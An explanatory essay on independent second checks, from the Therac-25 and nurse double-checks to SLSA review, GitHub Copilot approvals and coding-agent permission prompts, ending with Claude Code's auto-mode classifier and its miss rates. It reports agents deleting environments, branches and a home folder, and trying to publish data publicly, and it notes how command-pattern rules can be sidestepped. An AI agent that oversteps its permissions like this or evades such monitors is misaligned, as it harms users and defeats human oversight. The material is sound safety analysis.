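Operators used the P key often. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, more than eight times the daily number of warnings in the app store experiment. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

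Both conveniences contributed to an accident at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler on 21 March 1986. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs it from court testimony and other records. The patient was due to receive a radiation dose of 180 rads from an electron beam aimed at his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, the more common treatment, when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The console displayed "verified" and "beam ready".

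When the operator turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the console, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, so she pressed P to continue. But the first burst had already given him a massive overdose. He felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator had no working video or audio link to the room. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died five months after the accident.

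Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him moaning and ran into the room without pressing P. The one burst he had already received killed him.

The P key added a second burst to the first accident but did not cause either overdose, because both patients had received a dangerous dose before the machine paused. Reading the display more carefully would not have helped much. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the console reported an underdose, which gave an operator who trusted it good reason to continue.

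### What mattered more than the shortcuts

The cause in Tyler was a timing fault in the software. Once the program marked data entry as complete, it loaded the operating settings for the selected type of treatment and began to adjust the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. If the operator changed the type of treatment during that time, this part of the program could fail to register the change. Another part still detected it and moved the equipment in the beam's path to match. The machine was then set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and the program did not check for this mismatch.

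Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, and needed practice before he could edit the form fast enough. The return key therefore contributed by letting an experienced operator finish a correction during the few seconds in which the program could miss it. Retyping every value would probably have made the fault less frequent, but only by slowing operators down. The comparison that AECL had weakened would not have caught the fault, because the operator's corrected entry was right.

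An older machine, the Therac-20, provides the best evidence that the independence of the second check mattered most. It had the same software fault, but it also had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam and stopped it from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week when new students were training on it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the form in unusual ways. The fault that killed patients in Tyler was only a nuisance in Chicago, because the Therac-20's protective circuits did not depend on the software.

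The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection. Leveson and Turner criticise engineers for trusting software too much, and advise keeping standard hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent an unsafe operation, when adding computer control. Operators had little reason to complain about such an interlock, since it takes none of their time unless something goes wrong. So complaints led AECL to weaken the comparison of settings, but they do not explain the machine's most dangerous weakness, its reliance on software.

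AECL had also given this software little scrutiny. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, one person wrote it over several years, and AECL seems to have done very little testing of it separately from the machine. The company's first safety analysis excluded the software. After an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. That claim weakened another possible check, the doubts of the people using the machine. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed strange burns, the hospital staff did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of AECL's claim.

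A different software fault caused another accident in Yakima in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that it could not rely on software alone for safety, and in February it declared the Therac-25 defective. As Leveson and Turner recount, the FDA told AECL to correct the known software faults and add a hardware interlock to confirm the position of the turntable, the rotating part that puts the right equipment into the beam, before the beam could start. The FDA had also learned that pressing some ordinary editing keys at the wrong moment could start the beam.

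American and Canadian regulators had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment, and the recommendation lasted until August 1987. AECL's corrections included a separate circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected too much radiation. E. Miller, director of the FDA's Division of Standards Enforcement, wrote in a 1987 paper that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe.

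Once hospitals knew about the accidents, they too wanted more checks. At a meeting with AECL in March 1987, they said they were concerned that nobody independent had evaluated the software and that the machine kept no printed record for diagnosing faults. AECL's representative replied that an independent evaluation "might not be possible". A clinic in Halifax installed an additional dose monitor on its own. These users, like the people who asked Microsoft for one more UAC prompt, could now see what an extra check was for.

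### Nurses who check together

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that they should require this for fewer medicines. She bases her argument partly on an observational study that she and her colleagues carried out at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked.

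Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Each nurse was supposed to check the drug, the calculation and the prepared dose without telling the other what to expect. Nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, two nurses took part, but one told the other at least some of the details, which researchers call priming. A nurse who hears "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" may see what she expects. For the remaining 6.5%, the nurses skipped the double-check or left it incomplete.

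The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses had checked and 71 when they had not. These numbers are high partly because they include any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, they estimated that double-checking reduced the odds of an error by 11%. But the margin of error ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. They also observed too few independent checks to show whether those work.

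The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The study could not detect a benefit from the second check.

Double-checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Among 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require a second nurse, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a particular doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

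Westbrook's team later tested independent checks directly, in a simulation in which 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had caught errors at the same rate as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 88.6%. The actual improvement over working alone was only about half that large.

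Some of the shortfall may have come from errors that were hard for anyone to spot. Westbrook emphasises another cause, social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double-check. Among less experienced nurses, the rate was 73% alone and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance.

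*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* earlier reviewed 13 studies because it was unclear whether double-checking helped patients. Westbrook cites some evidence from an American children's intensive care unit that ended mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Researchers monitored 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay.

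This makes a good case for removing the double-checks nurses usually perform, but a weaker one against independent checks by experienced nurses, which caught more errors in the simulation. Nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward, but a hospital might manage them for a few especially dangerous medicines, where catching more errors matters most.

The Sydney hospital still required double-checks, and its managers had not given in to complaints, but the nurses' checks lost the independence that was supposed to make the rule work. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the main obstacles as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. More training would help little with most of these, so a hospital would need to provide more staff or require fewer checks.

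### Two-person review in SLSA

Software developers have argued more openly about whether a second person is worth the trouble. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users. Projects can claim a higher level as they adopt more protections. In SLSA's first version, published in 2021, the *Requirements* reserved the top level for projects in which two trusted people agreed to every change.

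Two-person review was meant to stop one dishonest developer, or a criminal using one developer's account, from altering the software alone. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* warned that someone could propose a change from one account and approve it from another, so projects had to make sure that the accounts belonged to different people. Changes by automated programs also needed human review. The document cited a researcher who tried to add vulnerabilities to Linux. Two-person review caught most of them but not all.

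SLSA included no measures to prevent reviewers from approving changes without reading them. It also let authors modify code after a reviewer had approved it, so an attacker could get approval for harmless code and then replace it. SLSA's developers knew this but thought that preventing it would reduce productivity too much, because code review was already too burdensome for most projects.

In 2023, SLSA's developers dropped two-person review from the standard, along with its other rules about source code. SLSA (2023) explained that adopters had found the old structure cumbersome because they had to meet requirements in four areas before they got credit for improvements in any one. The new version began with the process that turns source code into a finished program and left source code for later. At the time, SLSA's *Future directions* said only that the old source rules "may or may not"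 form the basis of new ones.

Disagreement was another obstacle. In April 2025, three people working on the standard wrote that its community had deferred two-person review because it could not agree on whether to include it (SLSA, 2025). Large companies often adopt the rule early, but small projects find it very difficult, and a project with one maintainer may have nobody else to ask. They still proposed bringing the rule back, because a revised list of threats had shown it to be the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering.

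An earlier SLSA draft required two people at the third level. The 2025 proposal moved this requirement to a new fourth level so that projects with a single maintainer could still reach the first three. SLSA (2025) released the new source rules that November as part of version 1.2.

The rule came back in SLSA's *Source*, which requires reviewers to approve the final version of the code, including any changes made during the review. This closes a gap that the rule's first version had left open for the sake of productivity. To limit the work, *Source* recommends that reviews cover at least the security of the code, so reviewers don't have to argue about trivial matters such as variable names. But a project can now permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates the outside code the project depends on.

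SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and a trusted robot as a robot that no single person can influence. An AI coding agent fits the second definition poorly because one person's instructions can determine what it writes.

### Who may approve an agent's code

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop code together, a proposed change is called a pull request. GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, can write a change and open the pull request. If the person who asked for the change could also approve it, the record would show an author and a reviewer, but only one human would have been involved. This closely resembles a case in SLSA's list of threats, in which one person uses two accounts.

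If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count a user's own approval of a pull request they requested from Copilot, so another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. While the agent was in preview, GitHub told users that they could not approve such a pull request at all.

This rule keeps a second person involved, but that person may be the only one who has read the code. Someone who asks an agent for a change may know only what they asked for, whereas writing it by hand would have given them a rough idea of what it contains. The first version of SLSA required two approvals when the proposer was not a trusted person. A GitHub project that wants two people to read an agent's code would likewise have to require two approvals, neither from the person who requested it.

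GitHub has made another check on the agent optional. Projects often test new code with automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, these workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledged that requiring approval protects users but slows testing, and announced that a project's administrators could turn the requirement off. It stayed on by default, so only projects that chose the risk loosened the check.

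In September 2026, GitHub went further and allowed an AI reviewer to replace a human one. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Any new change cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

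A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. If an administrator lets Copilot's approval count for those pull requests too, a change that one person requested could go into the software without anyone having read it. The remaining protection would depend on whether the reviewing model misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

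### Second checks that were missing

An accident that a second person could have prevented does not show that anyone had removed a two-person rule. One example is a reported disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where a tool that customers use to track their costs was unavailable for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that the newspaper's original report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

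The Decoder's summary of that report said that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had reviewed their changes. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that Kiro users at Amazon did not always have another person review the agent's code.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's account in February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied that a second event had affected AWS. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

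But Amazon listed "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the live systems that customers use) among the safeguards it added afterwards, and it did not defend its previous arrangements for peer review. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quoted the same measure. This suggests that the engineer could have reached the live system without a second person's agreement, whether or not AI was to blame. It does not suggest that Amazon once had such a rule and dropped it because engineers complained.

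A second check could also be useful under Amazon's preferred explanation. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion of the environment without anyone having to notice the danger. A reviewer would have had to recognise that the deletion was a bad idea, but could also have caught a harmful change that the engineer was entitled to make.

Hawaii's emergency agency had no two-person rule for missile alerts when it ran a drill without proper supervision on 13 January 2018. A warning officer mistook the drill's recorded message for a real attack warning and selected the live alert. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that the software then displayed the prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and the agency took 38 minutes to tell the public there was no missile, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

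The prompt could have caught an accidental click, but the officer meant to send the alert. Asking the same person to confirm didn't help because the officer answered from the same mistaken belief. Other officers in the room had heard the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" and knew it was a drill. The FCC therefore concluded, in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. In its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC confirmed that the officer's agency had not required a second approval before that day.

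Hawaii then introduced a two-person rule for tests and real alerts, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, an article by NPSTC, an American public safety communications council. The agency also required a supervisor at drills and prepared messages for correcting false alerts. The FCC recommended that other agencies have more than one authorised person validate an alert, and that software makers separate tests from live alerts. Separating them would help even if both officers were confused.

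Requiring a second officer also makes the agency more likely to hold back a real alert. If each officer would wrongly refuse 2% of real alerts, and they decide independently, requiring both to agree raises the rate of wrong refusals to about 4%. Waiting for the second officer also takes time that people under attack may not have. Hawaii accepted these drawbacks after everyone had seen the harm a false alert could do.

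Of these cases, the Therac-25's comparison of settings is the clearest example of a check that its maker weakened because users complained. SLSA's developers left out a second review of modified code to spare projects the work, but later added it. The Sydney nurses rarely followed their rule as written, and Amazon and Hawaii added theirs after something went wrong. A new check can still lose its independence, as the nurses' did. If the first officer in Hawaii says an attack is real and asks a colleague to confirm, the colleague may simply agree. The second officer needs to hear the original message and decide what it means before the first one speaks.

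## Switching approval off: permission prompts in coding agents

Reviewers on GitHub see an agent's code after the agent has written it. While the agent works, often on a programmer's own computer, usually only that programmer can stop it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Many users got tired of this and told it to stop asking. During 2026, Anthropic handed most of these approvals to a second AI model, first as an option and then by default.

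### How a coding agent works and where it asks

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness. The model can only produce text, so to read a file or run a program it writes a request, known as a tool call. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

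The harness shows a permission prompt before it carries out a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions such a check is meant to prevent. Agents at the company had deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and had tried to alter a live database.

Some tool calls use the harness's own functions for reading and editing files, and the harness can identify which file each call will affect. Others are shell commands, typed instructions that can start any program on the computer. The harness has only the text of a shell command from which to predict its effects.

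In *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) show how prompts add up during an ordinary task. When a user asked Kiro, the Amazon agent involved in the disputed AWS disruption, to fix a failing test, it paused for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file and before running the tests again. Each further attempt adds two approvals, one for the edit and one for the test run, so a repair that takes n attempts needs 2n + 1 approvals, or 11 for five attempts.

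The user can reduce the number of prompts with an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets matching actions run without asking again. In the five-attempt example, a rule for the test command would leave five prompts, and a rule for edits would leave six. Both rules together would leave none, but they permit much more than they appear to, because running the tests executes project code that the agent can now change freely. It could write a test that deletes the user's photos and then run it, without a prompt for either step.

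Zhong and colleagues compared the default behavior of several harnesses, five of which are in the table. The two middle columns apply only to the harness's own file functions. The entry for Claude Code describes manual approval.

| Agent | Changes to files in the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Asks | Asks | Optional |
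| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes | On |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Blocks | Optional |
| Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Asks | Blocks | Optional |

A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach. In Codex and Cursor, if a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness prompts the user to approve running it again outside, so a sandbox can itself cause prompts.

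Most of these harnesses also come with rules that sort shell commands into those to run, block or ask the user about. Claude Code had about 150 such rules and Codex 120, while Cursor had none by default. The rules compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, but an agent can often get the same result with different text. For instance, a rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files does not stop a short Python program from deleting them.

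### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the original default as "purposefully conservative". Users could not start a large task and walk away, because Claude Code would soon stop to ask them something.

Users could reduce the prompts in three ways: write allow rules, use a sandbox, or start Claude Code with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, which turned on bypass mode and let the agent act without asking. Anthropic considered the sandbox safe but laborious, since users had to configure it for each new capability. Allow rules took work too. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health called it tedious to compile lists of approved commands by hand. Bypass mode was the least safe of the three but also the easiest, because it needed no upkeep.

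Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in preview for customers on its Team plan. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then tries another way to do the task. Anthropic made the mode available to everyone on 10 July.

In March, Anthropic intended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. For someone who carefully approved every action, it was "arguably a regression". But on 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, regardless of how carefully the user reviewed actions.

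Anthropic justified the change by comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts", a much lower standard than a careful reviewer. The comparison is reasonable for a default, which has to suit people who never change their settings, but it gives careful reviewers no reason to switch. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.

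Willison (2026), an independent developer, reported that when he asked two people from the Claude Code team how Anthropic ran Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers would get an email before their default changed.

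By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, including for customers who used it through another company's cloud service. This applied to sessions in a terminal (the window where programmers type commands) or in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that had set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still started in manual mode.

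Anthropic has been stricter about unattended sessions. Some could previously start in auto mode, but in the newest versions they start in manual mode unless whoever set them up chose otherwise. In manual mode, with nobody there to answer, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Chrome likewise treats an unanswered notification request as a refusal.

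Anthropic also restricts who can loosen the check. Each project can have its own settings file, but Claude Code ignores an instruction in that file to start in auto or bypass mode. This is sensible because the file may have come from a stranger along with the rest of the project. Windows 7 testers asked for similar protection when they found that a program could turn off UAC.

Manual mode is still available, but its prompts for shell commands now include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". People therefore see the option to leave manual mode when they are most likely to want it.

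Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though the agent still asks them if the user's instructions call for it. These questions have a different purpose from permission prompts. They let the user correct a misunderstanding that a reviewer looking only for dangerous actions may miss.

### What the usage data show

Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. The refusal rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic did not explain the change. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

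When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, the paid testers refused only 13.6% of them. This is stronger evidence that people had stopped reading than either approval rate, neither of which proves it.

Claude Code users can also ask for a plan before the agent changes anything, and they reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That may be true, but rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. Someone who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change and get a better one, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary revisions. A plan is also much more likely than a test command to contain something the user doesn't want. The 39% rejection rate does show that people will say no when they have an opinion about what they are asked to approve.

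Allow rules are common, and many are extremely broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. The share of all users with an extremely broad rule was therefore about 48% if these percentages count all users, or about 24% if they count only users with rules.

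Another 2026 figure is that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is less informative because it combines users who turned off every prompt with those who only stopped prompts for one harmless command.

25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The approval rate leaves these sessions out because they produce almost no prompts to approve. If they contain a proportional share of dangerous actions, prompts can catch at most three-quarters of all dangerous actions, however carefully people read the prompts.

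Anthropic has detailed records of what its users click, but they don't show why users click or how many of the approved actions did harm. The company also used these figures to support a change to its own product.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In February 2026, before auto mode existed, Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reported that the figure was over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

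This could mean that experienced users replace one form of supervision with another, watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. But interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt.

Interrupting an agent works well when it is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but badly when it deletes something in less than a second or has already sent a password to a stranger.

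Anthropic saw the growing freedom users gave Claude Code as a sign of accumulating trust. It also cautioned, in a text The Greek Courier republished as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked about every action by default. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people switching to settings they would have preferred from the start. People who complete 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, since people who distrust agents have less reason to continue.

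### Amazon's Kiro keeps its prompts by default

Kiro's users also complained about approval prompts. Giri and Raina quote one who wrote that constant approval "kills momentum" on longer tasks, and another who was "really tired of approving every single request". Many users turned on "trust-all-tools", Kiro's bypass mode.

Amazon examined one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro. Kiro showed a permission prompt for 15.8% of its tool calls, and users accepted 97.1% of these prompts. At those rates, a session with 300 tool calls would produce about 47 prompts and one or two refusals. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted.

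Kiro's approval rate is almost identical to Claude Code's, although the two agents have different makers and rules. The share of Kiro sessions that start in bypass mode is about half as large. Kiro may have interrupted people less, since more than four-fifths of its tool calls ran without a prompt, but Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for Claude Code.

On 10 November 2026, Amazon added an automated review called "Approve for me". A model approves actions that look safe, blocks those that look unsafe, and refers unclear cases to the user. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it is off by default, and Amazon charges for it.

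Amazon employees had tried the feature for two weeks before the launch. In one week of that trial, existing rules handled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. The model referred about 2% of those to the user, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions overall. At that rate, a session with 300 tool calls would produce about two prompts from the model, plus any that the user's own rules required. Amazon's staff may have had more rules in place than ordinary customers, so customers might see a different number of prompts.

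Kiro applies a user's own rules before the automated review. If a user once allowed all Python commands in order to avoid prompts, the model will not review those commands either. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on. Many of its users have written them, so the automated reviewer probably checks considerably more commands as a result.

By July 2026, OpenAI's Codex also had an automated reviewer, in a mode called "Auto-review", and OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic's August announcement. Codex also has a "Full Access" mode, which Anthropic compares with Claude Code's bypass mode.

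### What developers say about their approvals

Two groups of researchers asked developers how they decide on an agent's requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. It asked how often they skipped close review when approving seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands or using the internet. Sixty-four percent said they often skipped it for at least one type.

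Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code does not make up for failing to check actions closely, because a command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

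Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to hope that publicising incidents will make people read prompts, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

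The survey also helps explain why users reject so many plans. When developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65% did so because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can use a plan to check the agent's direction before it starts, but they usually see much less of that direction in a prompt about one command.

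For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% reported reading them carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring".

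About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they behave as they say, they could pay little attention to routine prompts and still take reasonable care with dangerous ones. But an agent can hide a dangerous action inside a routine-looking command, which then lacks these warning signs.

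In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues cite, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could set rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them. When actions went beyond what the agent should have done, most went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. People may want to make the decisions themselves but be unable to give them enough attention later.

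Neither survey can provide a detection rate, because both rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. The answers also evidently depend a great deal on how the question is worded. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70% said in answer to another question that they paid close attention to permissions.

The studies have other weaknesses. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. They also didn't ask about allow rules, so they could not tell whether a developer who rarely reviewed an action had ignored a prompt or never seen one. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be sensible.

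About 22% of the survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions refused blanket approval and preferred to answer each request, a minority not visible in the usage data. A default that stops the prompts suits these people poorly, although they can change it.

### The user's part in reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were problem reports on GitHub. The collection included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of possible attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

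The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports (three-quarters), the model to 168, and the user's review to 105 (about a third). Careful approval might have prevented some of the harm, but better software could apparently have prevented more.

In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had let actions run without approval. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

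This does not establish how dangerous bypass mode is. The 80 reports make up 28% of the collection, not much more than the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. But the two figures cover different products and dates, and some reports describe weaknesses that researchers found without any user being harmed. People also have little reason to report a prompt that helped them avoid an accident, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents one.

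In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. One Codex user asked the agent to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense script of several commands. It also included an option to turn off later prompts for the command that edits files, though the user had asked for only one change.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell read the symbol as the user's home folder and deleted that instead. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice that the command lacked quotation marks or a backslash.

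Sometimes even an expert could not have judged the request from the prompt. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" is a routine way to install software, but it runs whatever code is in the file, and the command doesn't show that code.

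## Replacing the prompt: automated reviewers, sandboxes and undo

Showing a prompt less often does not help users answer it if the prompt does not show what "python3 setup.py" will do. Companies and researchers have therefore tried other ways to protect users of coding agents. A second AI model can review each command, a sandbox can limit what the command reaches, and a staging system can hold back the command's changes until someone has looked at them. How much safety users lose when a prompt is removed depends on which of these replaces it.

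### How auto mode decides

As Anthropic first described it in March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode lets actions run without review if they cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, or if they match the user's own narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. A second model, the classifier, checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

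The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

More than twenty default rules define what the classifier blocks, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, turning off logs or skipping review of changes to shared systems. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructed it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A user who writes "clean up my branches", for example, has not authorised a mass deletion.

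The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as file contents and web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow (prompt injection), and these could also mislead the classifier. The agent still reads the results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.

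This design leaves the classifier short of information. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot check whose job that is, because the list of jobs was in a tool result. But when Anthropic tested including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real cases of an agent overreaching. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether the agent was about to send code to a public or a private destination.

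When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

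### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of overreaching) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 invented data thefts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
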